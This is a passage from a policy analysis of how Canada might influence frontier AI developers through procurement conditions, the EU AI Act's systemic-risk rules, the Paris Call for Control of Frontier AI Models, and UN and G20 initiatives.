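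Conditions on federal purchases look like the most useful tool Canada can use by itself. They cost little and apply to Google as much as to OpenAI. The government's coming stake in Cohere will give it more influence, but only over Cohere. Access to the Canadian market could become a source of influence if Parliament passed a law on frontier models and Canada copied requirements that companies already meet elsewhere.

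### What the European Union can demand

The EU can already require much of what the Paris signatories only promise. Its AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to run standardised tests and report serious incidents, as Technomedia notes. Providers must also reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025 and apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which the leading models exceed.

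The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer may well be able to turn away an outside evaluator without breaking its word under the Paris Call, but in the EU the Commission can order it to give access and fine it for refusing.

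In 2025, Meta refused to sign the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed. Meta gave up a convenient way to demonstrate compliance, but it still has to obey the act if it offers a covered model in Europe. Canada has no similar law behind the Paris Call, so Meta has no obligations to Canadians under it.

The EU's power over these companies is also limited. The Commission has been able to fine them for only four months, and fining an American developer could provoke the US government. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and later. The act is much less useful against a model that a developer keeps for its own staff, while the Paris Call at least includes a promise about shutdown for such models.

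Canada has no law or office with powers over frontier models comparable to the EU's, and Bill C-34 would not create such powers. Canada also has less than a tenth of the EU's population of about 450 million, so a Canadian copy of the AI Act would have less influence on developers.

Canada could still benefit from the European law with little effort. Developers already write risk assessments and incident reports for the EU, but Canada does not automatically receive them. The federal government could require any company that sells it a frontier model to share the same documents in confidence. Developers would struggle to call this an unreasonable burden, since they have already written the documents. Canada's digital partnership with the EU would be an obvious place to arrange a similar exchange between officials.

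### Where the effort may go next

Ottawa's list from the evening of 9 November had six states. Technomedia, citing the Élysée's list as of 10 November, counts twelve, along with ten companies and seven civil society organisations. Kenya is one of the additions, which makes the group a little less European. The Dutch list includes Britain and Japan, but the Élysée's list has neither, which is good evidence against the Dutch list because the Élysée organised the signing. More small states would give the declaration wider support but little extra influence over developers, so Google's signature would matter more than those of another six governments.

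On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Canada had already accepted part of the idea in September by signing the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The UN includes the United States and China, but each can veto a resolution in the Security Council. The General Assembly could adopt a framework over their objections, though its resolutions do not bind them.

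Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to work towards common global principles and standards for AI, a goal Prime Minister Burnham set out at the UN General Assembly in September, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). His proposal, now called the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). These measures are close to those in the Paris Call, and Canada, as a G20 member, will help decide whether the wording becomes firmer.

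The G20 would bring in the governments missing from Paris. The United States and China are both members, but of the six states on Ottawa's list, only Canada and France are. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. That will be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes a plan that has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, on a tight schedule and despite internal disagreements. If a G20 text needs Washington's consent, it may well be weaker than the one Canada has already signed. The members could also proceed without that consent, as they did in November 2025, when the leaders in Johannesburg adopted a declaration despite an American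 boycott of the summit.

Britain is also putting this agreement ahead of its own AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a fair reason to wait, because a common standard would spare companies from conflicting national rules. But if Canada waited too, the United States and China could delay British and Canadian laws by refusing to agree. The EU legislated without waiting and can now bring a working system to the negotiations.

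Carney has reason to take the G20 seriously. The Financial Stability Board, his model for an international AI body, came out of the G20 summit in London in April 2009, when Britain also held the presidency. The United States and China are both members of that board, but they joined after a banking crisis had already done them serious harm, and neither has yet suffered anything comparable from AI.
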